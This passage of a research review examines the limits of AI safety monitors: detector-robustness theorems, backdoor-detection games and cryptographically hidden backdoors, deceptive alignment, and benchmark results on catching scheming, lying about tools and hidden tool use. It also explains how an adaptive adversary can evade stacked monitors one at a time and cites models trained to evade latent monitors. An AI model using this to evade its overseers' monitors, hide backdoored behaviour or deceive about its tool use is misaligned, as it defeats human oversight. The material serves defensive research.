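Applying the converse construction to RobustBench's best classifier gives a slow detector that is robust on 73.71% of images for changes of up to 16/255. However, it would be useless as a monitor for most purposes, because it would reject about 20% of the unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly. It rejects these images because a change of 8/255 or less is enough to alter the label the classifier gives them.

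Robust classifiers also make more errors on unaltered images than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found them 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. Earlier theorists proved that for some tasks a classifier must give up accuracy to gain robustness. Through Tramèr's reduction, a limit of this kind on classifiers at distance ε also limits detectors at distance 2ε. (The paper gives the second distance as ε/2, but its theorem supports only 2ε.)

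### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Many of the papers reported only a false positive rate and a miss rate, so he combined these into a limit on the robust risk:

R_det(ε) ≤ FPR + miss rate + error rate on unaltered inputs

For example, on CIFAR-10, Raghuram and colleagues' 2021 detector wrongly flagged up to 20% of unaltered images and missed up to 19% of attacks, and its classifier mislabelled 5% of unaltered images. These error rates add up to 44%, so the results amount to a claim of at least 56% robust accuracy. The implied accuracy may be higher, because the sum counts some images twice.

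The table shows the eight claims about CIFAR-10. In the first four rows, the distance is the straight-line distance between two images, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the other four, it is the largest change to any one colour value.

| Distance ε | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's results at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
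| 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

Every row but one implies a slow classifier better than any that researchers had built. Across the audit's three datasets, 12 of the 14 detectors implied such a classifier, and none of their papers claimed that advance. Tramèr describes the 12 as far beyond the state of the art, which slightly overstates the results for three of them, whose margins were 2, 4 and 7 percentage points. The classifiers implied by the other nine beat the best existing one by at least 11 points in every test.

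Some of the claims look too good even by today's standards. The last two rows imply about 80% robust accuracy at 10/255 and 13/255, but RobustBench's best model reaches only 73.71% at the easier distance of 8/255.

Raghuram and colleagues also reported good detection of handwritten digits for changes of up to 8.9. This result is impossible because the average digit in that dataset is closer than 8.9 to some image of a different digit. The adversary could swap one genuine digit for another, and no detector could tell that the input had been changed.

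Most of these detectors looked strong because their developers had tested them only on fixed attacks. A few developers, including Raghuram and colleagues, tested adaptive attacks, but their attacks were probably too weak. Other researchers later broke many of the 14 detectors with stronger attacks.

Tramèr recommends using the theorem to check whether a new detector's claim is plausible before anyone has broken the detector. The reader halves the distance in the claim and looks up the robust accuracy of the best classifier at that distance. If the detector's robust accuracy is much higher, either its developers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or the claim is wrong. The theorem can't be used to tell which, but Tramèr thinks an error is more likely, especially when the detector is a simple statistical test on a network's features. Passing the check is no evidence that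 a detector works. The detector in the 8/255 row of the table passes, but its developers could still have overestimated its robust accuracy.

The robustness of certified defences can't have been overestimated in this way, because it comes with a mathematical proof. The best certified classifier that Tramèr found had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. So in practice, letting a defence reject inputs seems to double the distance it can handle and do little else. The theorem alone doesn't predict such a close match, because it allows unlimited computing time, and with that anyone can certify a classifier by checking every possible change.

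### How much a slow classifier proves

The search in the recipe is far too slow for real images. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and a perturbation of up to 4/255 allows each one up to nine settings, so the number of candidates has more than 2,900 digits. A sceptic could therefore accept that good detectors imply good but slow classifiers without finding this suspicious, since nobody has tried to build classifiers this slow.

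Tramèr replies that robust classifiers don't seem to be limited by computing power. On CIFAR-10, the standard method, which trains a classifier on adversarial images, reaches 100% robust accuracy on its training images and fails only on new ones. For one artificial task, theorists have proved that more robustness requires more data, however much computing is available. The recipe needs no extra data and uses its extra computing only after training, to search around each input. He admits the question is open.

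Computing power matters in some special cases. Some artificial classification tasks have robust classifiers that no efficient method can learn. An efficient detector might still exist for such a task, because it would imply only a slow classifier. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which a defender who does extra computing after the input arrives can succeed where every fixed model with the same training budget fails. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and an artificial task, so it shows that such a gap can exist, but not that one exists for photographs or prompts.

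RobustBench excludes defences that run an optimisation loop on each input, since these often make attacks harder to find without making the model much more robust. Tramèr's slow classifier would be such a defence. The audit therefore compares slow classifiers with a public record that covers only fast ones. Many of the audited detectors were later broken, which suggests that the comparison was still a good guide.

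A defender can also do better by seeing the test inputs before choosing a model, which Tramèr's theorem doesn't allow for. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines this with a reject option and uses Tramèr's construction in its proof. In its analysis, the combination can withstand changes three times as large as seeing the test inputs alone can, although the method may fail to find a suitable model. In its experiments, a practical version had 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier. That is less impressive when compared with an ordinary classifier at half the distance, which could already reach about 79% at 4/255. A developer who searches stored conversations for harm does see the test inputs in advance, and EleutherAI's detectors also did better when they could use a whole batch.

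### From images to prompts

Tramèr's proof covers activation monitors on image classifiers, and many of the 14 detectors were monitors of this kind. The argument applies to language models only by analogy, because the adversary faces different limits.

The theorem requires a limit on how much the adversary can change the input. One could measure changes to a prompt by counting edited tokens, as Li and colleagues did in their tests of SAE features. This count satisfies the triangle inequality, so a monitor that withstood any ten edits would give a slow classifier that withstood any five. But a user who wants a jailbreak doesn't have to start from a particular prompt or stop after ten edits, and a role-play jailbreak can add hundreds of words. A limit large enough to include such prompts would also let the adversary turn one ordinary prompt into another with a different correct label. No detector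 that accepts both prompts could then be robust, just as no detector could be for the handwritten digits, so there would be no robust detector to turn into a classifier.

The true label must also stay the same under every permitted change to the input. This is reasonable for photographs, since a picture of a cat still shows a cat when each colour value shifts slightly, but a single edit can reverse the meaning of a prompt. A theorem for prompts would need a distance measure based on meaning, so that any prompt close to a harmful request is also harmful. No such measure is available, and small changes in meaning can add up over a series of paraphrases.

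A natural limit on the adversary may not be a distance in the sense the proof requires. Tramèr gives the example of adversarial patches, where the adversary may repaint one connected area of an image. Two small patches in opposite corners don't amount to one patch of twice the size, so the triangle inequality fails. Jailbreaking suffixes cause a similar problem. If the adversary may only append tokens, appending more can't turn the altered prompt back into the original, and the proof depends on finding the original from the altered version. Allowing deletions too would repair the proof, but the detector would then have to withstand deletions that this adversary can't make.

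One could instead apply the theorem to activations, treating the layers after the monitored one as the classifier and the activation as their input. Distances between activations satisfy the triangle inequality, so the proof would work for an adversary who could move an activation by a limited amount without changing the correct response. But a prompt writer has no such limit, because rewording a prompt may move the activation very far.

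Detecting an attack and answering correctly despite it may not be equivalent for language models, which write text instead of choosing from a short list of labels. In an earlier version of *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) found the two equivalent for classification but not for a generative task, where an input can have many valid answers.

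Palumbo and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Goldwasser and others that, for certain problems, gives guarantees against arbitrary test inputs, however much the adversary has changed them. The guarantees require that the defender may reject inputs and sees them in advance. The method performed poorly against strong attacks when researchers tried it with deep networks.

A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on a distance or a slow search, does apply to language models. A developer can have the model refuse whenever its monitor raises a flag. If every prompt that elicited harmful help raised a flag, no one could jailbreak the model and monitor together. Anyone who claims that a monitor with a low FPR can't be evaded is therefore also claiming to have solved jailbreaking, and other researchers should be as critical of the first claim as they would be of the second. The argument shows that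 building such a monitor is at least as hard as solving jailbreaking, not that it is impossible. Kramár and colleagues report no significant progress against adaptive attacks with their own probes.

In his audit, Tramèr could also quantify his doubts, because image researchers had agreed on datasets, distance measures and a standard set of attacks. Readers of a new paper on activation monitors have no comparable record to consult, so to judge its claims they have to find out who attacked the monitor, what the attackers knew about it and how long they tried.

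*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, December 2024) found that adversaries could evade supervised probes, SAE monitors and anomaly detectors on language models. Later work on adaptive attacks supports this finding.

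## When the adversary changes the model: what theory says can be detected

An attacker who only writes prompts has to work with the model as it is, but one who supplies or alters the model can change what it computes. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defender can catch such a change as it takes effect. In their game, an attacker inserts a backdoor and a defender must recognise the input that triggers it. The defender may examine the model in any way, including reading its activations, so if no defender can win, no activation monitor can either.

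### The backdoor game

The functions in the game answer every input with 0 or 1. A language model gives longer answers, but one can read them one bit at a time. All functions come from a fixed class, such as all networks of a certain size. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from that distribution gives the trigger, x*.
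3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must answer differently from f on x*, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender has to decide which of the two it is.

The defender has a complete description of the function and can try it on random inputs, but never sees the other function. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The defender's confidence is the share of games a method wins against the best attacker.

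The defender's position in the game is close to that of a developer who receives trained weights from someone else. However, the developer may also have a trusted set of examples, while the defender has only the outputs of the function it received, a few of which the attacker may have altered.

### Why the trigger has to be random

An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick two functions that differ on only a few inputs, use one of those inputs as the trigger, and call either function the original. The defender would have no basis for deciding which function was the original and which was backdoored.

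Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a class of functions that each return 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. If the inputs are 20-bit strings, there are about a million of them. The attacker has to choose the original function before the trigger is drawn at random, so the trigger will almost never be that function's special input. The backdoored function must then return 1 on the trigger to differ from the original there, which makes the trigger its special input. The defender can flag any input on which the function returns 1, and will be wrong about once in a million games.

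If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the functions, it can choose an original function whose special input is the trigger and a backdoored function whose special input is somewhere else at random. This removes an existing backdoor instead of inserting a new one. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a function with one random special input, along with an unrelated random input, and can only guess.

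Real attackers choose their triggers, so proofs that a defender can win cover only attackers whose method works for most triggers, not those who pick a convenient one. The impossibility results still hold when attackers choose their triggers, because an attacker with more freedom is at least as hard to catch.

### How rare the altered answers have to be

How often the defender can win depends on how varied the functions in the class are. The usual measure of this variety is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

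One example is the class of functions that output 1 inside some interval of the number line and 0 outside it. Given two points, an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone, so all four patterns are possible. Given three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension of this class is 2. In a class with a higher VC dimension, a function's outputs on some inputs reveal less about its outputs on others, and a learner needs more examples. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the game was developed.

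If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

The symbol Θ means the formula gives the term's size only up to a constant factor. The defender gets close to certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

The defence that achieves this learns the function again from scratch:

1. Collect the function's answers on a batch of random inputs.
2. From this batch alone, predict the answer on the suspicious input.
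3. Repeat with fresh batches and take a majority vote.
4. Raise a flag if the vote disagrees with the answer the function actually gives.

With batches of about 1/(5ε) inputs, at least four in five batches contain no altered answers. A learner trained on one of these batches learns only from the original function's answers, so it usually predicts the original answer on the trigger, which differs from the backdoored function's answer. The vote makes it unlikely that batches with altered answers decide the outcome. Larger batches would make each prediction more accurate, but more of them would contain altered answers. The defence also requires a random trigger, because the learner gets some inputs wrong and an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick one of those.

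The table applies the result to a class with a VC dimension of 1,000. The formula omits a constant needed to calculate the confidence, but the proof shows that this constant lies between about 1/2 and 15.

| | ε = 0.00001 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| VC · ε | 0.01 | 1 |
| Inputs per batch | 20,000 | 200 |
| Guaranteed limit on the learner's error rate | 5% | none |
| Best possible confidence | between 85% and 99.5% | about 50% |

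In the second column, the attacker may alter one answer in 1,000. The defender can avoid altered answers only by keeping the batches too small for the learner to learn the function.

A confidence of 99.5% doesn't mean the defender can tell 99.5% of triggers from harmless inputs. The attack that sets this limit uses 999 rare inputs, each with a probability of 0.00001, and one common input that makes up 99% of the distribution. The original answers on the rare inputs are random, so an altered answer looks like any other. If the trigger is the common input, the attacker can't alter the answer without exceeding ε, and the defender wins by default.

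The defender's best strategy is to flag every rare input. This catches every working trigger but also flags about 1% of harmless inputs, and nothing distinguishes these from the triggers. Anomaly detectors on activations had a similar problem with unfamiliar harmless text.

If a model with 8 billion parameters had a VC dimension of 8 billion, then in the worst case an attacker who could alter one answer in 8 billion would reduce the defender to guessing. Such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, as ARC acknowledges, and learning often works much better than they suggest. The defence relies on learning, so it would benefit from this. But the defence would also require retraining the model many times. The proof needs about 1,000 repetitions to keep the risk from bad batches below 1%.

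Christiano and colleagues describe a second defence that starts from the function the defender received. The defender picks a random neighbour, meaning a function that mostly agrees with the one received, and compares the two answers on the suspicious input. The original and backdoored functions have nearly the same neighbours, so a random neighbour is unlikely to give the altered answer. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the defender needs only one draw. For a neural network, they suggest approximating the draw by randomly changing the weights.

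### When the defender has limited time

The learner used in the first theorem takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders whose running time is at most polynomial in the input length. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, the defender can use it in the same voting scheme, so the class is also efficiently defendable.

A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. In a suitable class of random functions, any two functions differ on about half the inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but the attacker can't find two that are nearly the same, so the defender can win by accepting everything. This class is artificial, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural example.

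The main negative result concerns polynomial-size Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates that can express essentially anything a neural network can. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing on this class, even if the backdoored function differs from the original only on the trigger.

The proof uses an original function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. It relies on two cryptographic tools:

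- A punctured key gives every answer except the one on the trigger, which still looks random to whoever holds the key.
- An obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour it came from.

The argument uses an intermediate circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct answer for the trigger. This circuit behaves exactly like the original, so the defender can't tell the two apart after obfuscation. The backdoored circuit differs from the intermediate one only in containing the wrong answer. The punctured key doesn't reveal which answer is correct, so the defender can't detect this change either. The backdoored circuit is therefore indistinguishable from the original.

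A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game. For inputs of 100 bits, ε is about 8 in 10³¹, far smaller than 1/VC even for a VC dimension in the billions. The two circuits differ, but nobody can find the difference in a reasonable time. An activation monitor is an efficient defender, so no monitor can be guaranteed to work on every network an attacker might build.

### A class in which a backdoor always leaves a trace

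An efficient defender can win on decision trees if all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, follows a branch based on its value, and ends at a leaf that gives the output. The defence counts how many different bits the tree read before reaching a leaf, and flags the input if there were too many.

If the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence, the defender flags any input for which the tree checked 17 or more bits. Each leaf that deep receives less than 0.00001 of all inputs, so together they receive less than 1%, which keeps the false positive rate below 1%.

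The defence catches the trigger because the backdoored tree nearly always sends it to a leaf more than 16 checks deep. The backdoored tree alters the answer for every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both the original and the backdoored tree. If both leaves were at most 16 checks deep, these inputs would make up at least one in 2³² of all inputs, or about 2 in 10 billion. An attacker limited to one altered answer in 10 billion would exceed that limit, so at least one of the leaves must be deeper. The original tree rarely sends a random trigger to a deep leaf, so the deeper leaf is nearly always in the backdoored tree.

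Of the defences in the paper, this one most resembles an activation monitor. It examines how the function computed its answer on a single input, and it needs no labelled examples of harm and no retraining. It works because a decision tree must check many bits to make a rare exception, so a backdoor always leaves an unusual trace. Developers of unsupervised monitors hope that backdoors in neural networks leave similar traces.

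The same idea fails for logical formulas, at least in its simplest form, which is to record which combinations of inputs each gate normally receives and flag unusual ones. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which Christiano and colleagues reproduce. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 on one additional input, the trigger, in which every bit except the last is 1. Its gates are arranged so that, on random inputs, each gate receives every possible combination at least one time in eight. The trigger therefore gives no gate an unusual combination, even though the formula's output is wrong.

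Rewriting the backdoored formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active except on the trigger. Whether the backdoor leaves a visible trace therefore depends on how the formula is written as well as on what it computes. The example rules out only detectors that check each gate separately.

### Looking for a backdoor without the trigger

In the game, the defender has the suspicious input. An auditor who examines a model before deployment has to find a backdoor without that input, which can be much harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan classifier. The company could hide a backdoor in it and then charge applicants for small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

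Their first construction adds a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer if it is. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find any input that activates the backdoor, even if it can read the classifier's code.

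An auditor could never activate this backdoor, but detecting its use at runtime is much easier. Goldwasser and colleagues do not hide the signature check, so a defender who knows where it is could monitor it and flag every input with a valid signature.

The second construction hides the backdoor from an auditor who has the complete weights and training data. The dishonest company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. If certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honest model. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose random first-layer weights stay fixed during training, and developers train language models very differently. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding a single vector, the key, to any input. Anyone who sees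 an input with and without the change can subtract one from the other to obtain the key and use the backdoor themselves.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to some deep networks. The honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing time doesn't help an auditor tell them apart. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. The construction applies only to a narrow class of networks, those whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose remaining layers roughly preserve distances.

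Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on 15% of its inputs. Instead of asking it for x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks for x + u and y − u, and has the program add the two results. Each question is random on its own, so it rarely matches an input chosen by an attacker, and a majority vote over several values of u removes most remaining errors. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) develop defences of this kind in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for tasks in which the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple rules. Their attacker may choose the input but not the task, which is the reverse of the backdoor game. They have no such method for language, because nobody knows how to replace a question about language with random ones that determine its answer.

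### What this implies for trained networks

The circuit theorem rules out a guarantee of detection for every possible set of weights. It doesn't imply that backdoors in real language models are hard to catch, because the proof uses cryptography that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. ARC considers obfuscation in a looser sense much more plausible, since researchers still can't interpret most of what trained networks compute.

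Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on how it enters the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those labels, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same training procedure. The attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

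Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers and 10,000 trigger examples. When the rule depended on the number at one secret position, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sets of models stayed at chance accuracy, about 50%. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

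This helps only a defender who has examples of the trigger. Kaneko partly addresses this limitation by using an existing method to search a backdoored model for likely triggers. When a rule required several particular strings to appear together, the defender could learn it this way with up to eight strings, but usually failed with ten. The result also doesn't cover suppliers who write the weights directly.

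Christiano and colleagues also had in mind deceptive alignment, a kind of backdoor in which a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. The trigger is whatever convinces the model that training is over. ARC argues that the model could act differently only rarely on training inputs, since training would otherwise remove the behaviour. The first theorem favours the defender under that condition. But the trigger isn't random, and a model retrained from scratch might become deceptive for the same reasons, so ARC doubts that the voting defence would work.

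ARC is more hopeful about two other approaches. The first is a defence like the one for decision trees. It might recognise the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training, because that mechanism would be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. The second is to use records of training, since developers can observe the whole process. These records might give a defender an advantage similar to holding the original secret key in the circuit construction, which would let the defender compute the correct answer and spot the trigger immediately.

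### A model that learns to keep its score low

Unlike the attacker in the game, a model trained against a monitor can misbehave often, because nothing limits how often its answers change as long as the monitor's score stays low. It also has to evade only one particular monitor, such as a Mahalanobis detector, rather than every efficient defender, so it may not need cryptography.

No amount of training against the defence would help a decision tree evade it, because every tree that makes a sufficiently rare exception has to check many bits. Christiano and colleagues have no comparable theorem for neural networks, so whether a model can learn to evade an anomaly detector remains a question for experiments. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) report that anomaly detection constrained a model they had trained to evade monitors,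 but argue that it would probably not be enough against a model that had learned to evade them on its own.

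## Combining layers and monitors

A monitor that fails on one kind of harm may still be useful alongside other monitors. Developers can run several on the same conversation or build one that reads many layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains the reasoning with the Swiss cheese model of safety, in which each protection is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up.

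### How errors combine

Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and the developer acts whenever any of them flags a case. If their errors are independent, all three miss a harmful case with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. If they all miss the same cases, the combination misses 20%, the same as one monitor alone. The combined false alarm rate is 3% if the monitors never flag the same harmless case.

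The developer could also require two or three flags. The table assumes that errors are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that multiplying the miss rates gives the wrong answer when they are not.

| Flags required | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| At least two | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.0001% |

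To compare the first rule fairly with a single monitor, the developer has to hold the total FPR at 1%, so each of the three monitors gets an FPR of about 0.33%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, each monitor then misses about 32% of harmful cases instead of 20%. With independent errors, the combination misses only 3.4%. But if the monitors miss the same cases and raise different false alarms, the combination misses 32%, compared with 20% for a single monitor.

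Real monitors usually fall between these extremes because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose a fifth of harmful cases are hard, and each monitor misses 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. Each monitor still misses 20% of harmful cases overall. About 10% get past all three, roughly 13 times the 0.8% expected if the monitors' errors were independent.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study that found this pattern in seven jailbreak defences, including two probes on a model's activations, tested against one adaptive adversary. The misses were positively correlated in all 15 measurable pairs, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75, compared with 0.56 in the example above. More attacks got past all the defences than multiplying their miss rates would predict. When the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty, nearly all the correlations disappeared.

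Building the monitors separately may not prevent shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a test in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 programs to one specification. Many of the programs failed in the same ways. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) reports that monitors converge as they become more competent, so combining better monitors may also add less.

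The best rule also depends on how common harm is and how much misses and false alarms cost. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested an SAE monitor on the small model GPT-2, assuming that a missed error cost $50 and a false alarm $0.42. With 2% of outputs wrong, using the SAE features alone was cheaper than combining them with another check. When errors were more common, it became cheaper to act on a flag from either the SAE features or the other check.

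### An adversary who chooses the case

The 0.8% figure is an average over a fixed set of harmful cases, but an adaptive adversary can keep looking for a case that all three monitors miss. If each attempt has a 0.8% chance of success, the adversary needs 125 attempts on average and has a 91% chance of success within 300. The adversary can then reuse the successful prompt, which all three monitors will miss every time, even though their errors were independent across random prompts.

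A guided search can be much faster. If the adversary can see which monitor raised the flag, and can lower one monitor's score without raising the others, they can evade the monitors one at a time. Evading three monitors then takes about three times as much work as evading one, instead of 25 times. A developer can make this harder by not revealing which monitor raised a flag.

A second monitor helps most against such an adversary if evading it conflicts with evading the first or with doing the harm. A low correlation between the two monitors on ordinary cases does not guarantee such a conflict.

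### The MOOD benchmark

To test whether a combination catches unforeseen failures, researchers need failures that are missing from the monitors' training data. These are hard to find for existing guard models, which companies train on very large safety datasets. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors for MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the benchmark they released in May 2026, and left certain failures out of the training data.

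The guard models learned from 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The test data contain seven kinds of failure that the training data exclude. Four involve unusual prompts, such as jailbreaks and requests that need a missing tool. In the other three, only the assistant's answers are unusual. Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training data for each kind of failure. It usually reported matches in under 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

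They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind, or about 22. To combine a guard model with an anomaly detector, they used a weighted sum:

S = S_guard + λ · S_anomaly

They chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations. This choice requires no examples of the unseen failures.

One of their anomaly scores is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's own activation, taken at the last token and final layer. Another is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. They also tried taking the highest score from an ensemble of five guard models. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

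| Test set | One guard model | Five guard models | One + Mahalanobis | One + Mahalanobis + perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.2% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
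| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 80.4% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unseen failures alone, the averages are 31.3%, 29.5%, 38.1% and 39.2%, so the best combination misses about three in five unseen failures.

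### Why four more guard models did not help

An ensemble is supposed to help because its members may score unfamiliar data differently, so that at least one score is high. Feng and colleagues found that the scores of their five guard models were highly correlated. The models were trained on the same labelled conversations, so they probably made the same errors, such as treating tool calls as safe. Taking the highest score also raises the scores of safe conversations and therefore the threshold, which may explain why the ensemble did slightly worse than a single model.

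The Mahalanobis score can add information because it responds to directions that the guard model's output ignores. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, built on Qwen2.5 32B, and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. They report that the detector helped most on test sets far from this line, but they measured the gains relative to the guard model's recall, which was close to zero on those sets. In percentage points, recall rose most on jailbreaks, from 32.0% to 54.2%, while on insecure code it rose only from 0.0% to 3.2%.

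Perplexity helped detect flattery, where many of the words are unusual. It did little for lies about tools, because averaging over the whole conversation dilutes the few surprising tokens. Adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis score cut recall on hidden tool use from 8.5% to 2.2%. A weighted sum can therefore miss harm that one of its scores would have caught alone, unlike a rule that flags a conversation when any score is high.

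The size of the Mahalanobis gain also depended on which activations the detector used. Feng and colleagues tried six versions, which took activations from either the original or the guard model and combined tokens in one of three ways. The version in the table raised the average by 6.0 points, while the other five raised it by 0.5 to 1.8. They compared the versions on the unseen failures, which a developer could not do. Across the six models they tested, the version in the table added 2.6 to 7.6 points.

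Adding the Mahalanobis score helped less at a stricter threshold. It raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2% FPR, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5% FPR. These figures come from an appendix whose results at 1% FPR differ from the main ones by up to about two points, so the 1.2-point gain at 0.5% FPR could be close to zero.

Feng and colleagues report that adding anomaly detection improved recall more than using a guard model 20 times larger. This holds for the Qwen2.5 models, where the smallest model with both anomaly scores reached 36.7% and the largest guard model alone reached 36.0%, but not for Gemma 2, where the corresponding figures are 34.8% and 40.4%.

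More varied training data could be an alternative to anomaly detection. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original data plus six of the seven unseen failures, then tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six guard models that had each seen only one of the extra failures, counting a case as caught if any of the six flagged it. On Gemma 2 2B, the single model caught 70% of scheming, compared with 36% for the six together. The six did better on flattery, catching 50% compared with the single model's 43%. The comparison favours the six models because each has its own 1% false-positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations. Neither approach caught more than 0.3% of insecure code.

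### False alarms on harmless Swahili

The guard model built on Gemma 2 9B flagged none of the 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, but it flagged 98.4% of them when the Mahalanobis score was added. The same monitor caught 1.8% of insecure code, so a conversation's unusualness poorly predicted whether it was harmful.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut false alarms to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. A few examples can have this much effect because Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance of the normal data. If the normal data hardly vary in the direction that separates Swahili from English, even 20 distant examples greatly increase the variance there. Harmful Swahili conversations would then look less unusual too, so the guard model would have to catch them. The false alarm rate is still far above the 1% the threshold was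 meant to allow.

MOOD consists of fixed conversations, so its results do not show how these combinations would do against an adversary who knew the scores and the weight λ.

### Scoring the change between layers

In April 2026, Min and colleagues published layerwise convergence fingerprints, a method that assumes a model's activations change smoothly from layer to layer on normal inputs and that an attack or backdoor causes an unusual jump at some layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) takes a similar approach, fitting an anomaly detector to the activation paths of harmless inputs.

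Min and colleagues' detector computes one Mahalanobis distance per layer. From each distance, it subtracts the layer's average on the 200 clean examples, then divides by the layer's standard deviation on those examples, so that all layers are on the same scale. It then combines the scaled scores into a second Mahalanobis distance, D.

The second distance depends on the pattern of scores across layers as well as their size. Suppose two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.8. An input that scores 2 standard deviations above average at both layers has D = 2.1. An input that scores 2 standard deviations above average at one layer and average at the other has D = 3.3, because the two scores rarely differ this much.

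To set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out each clean example in turn, recompute the second distance from the other 199, and score the one they left out. But each layer's averages and standard deviations still include that example, which makes its score a little too low. This may help explain why the detector flagged more harmless inputs than intended on every model. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small sample.

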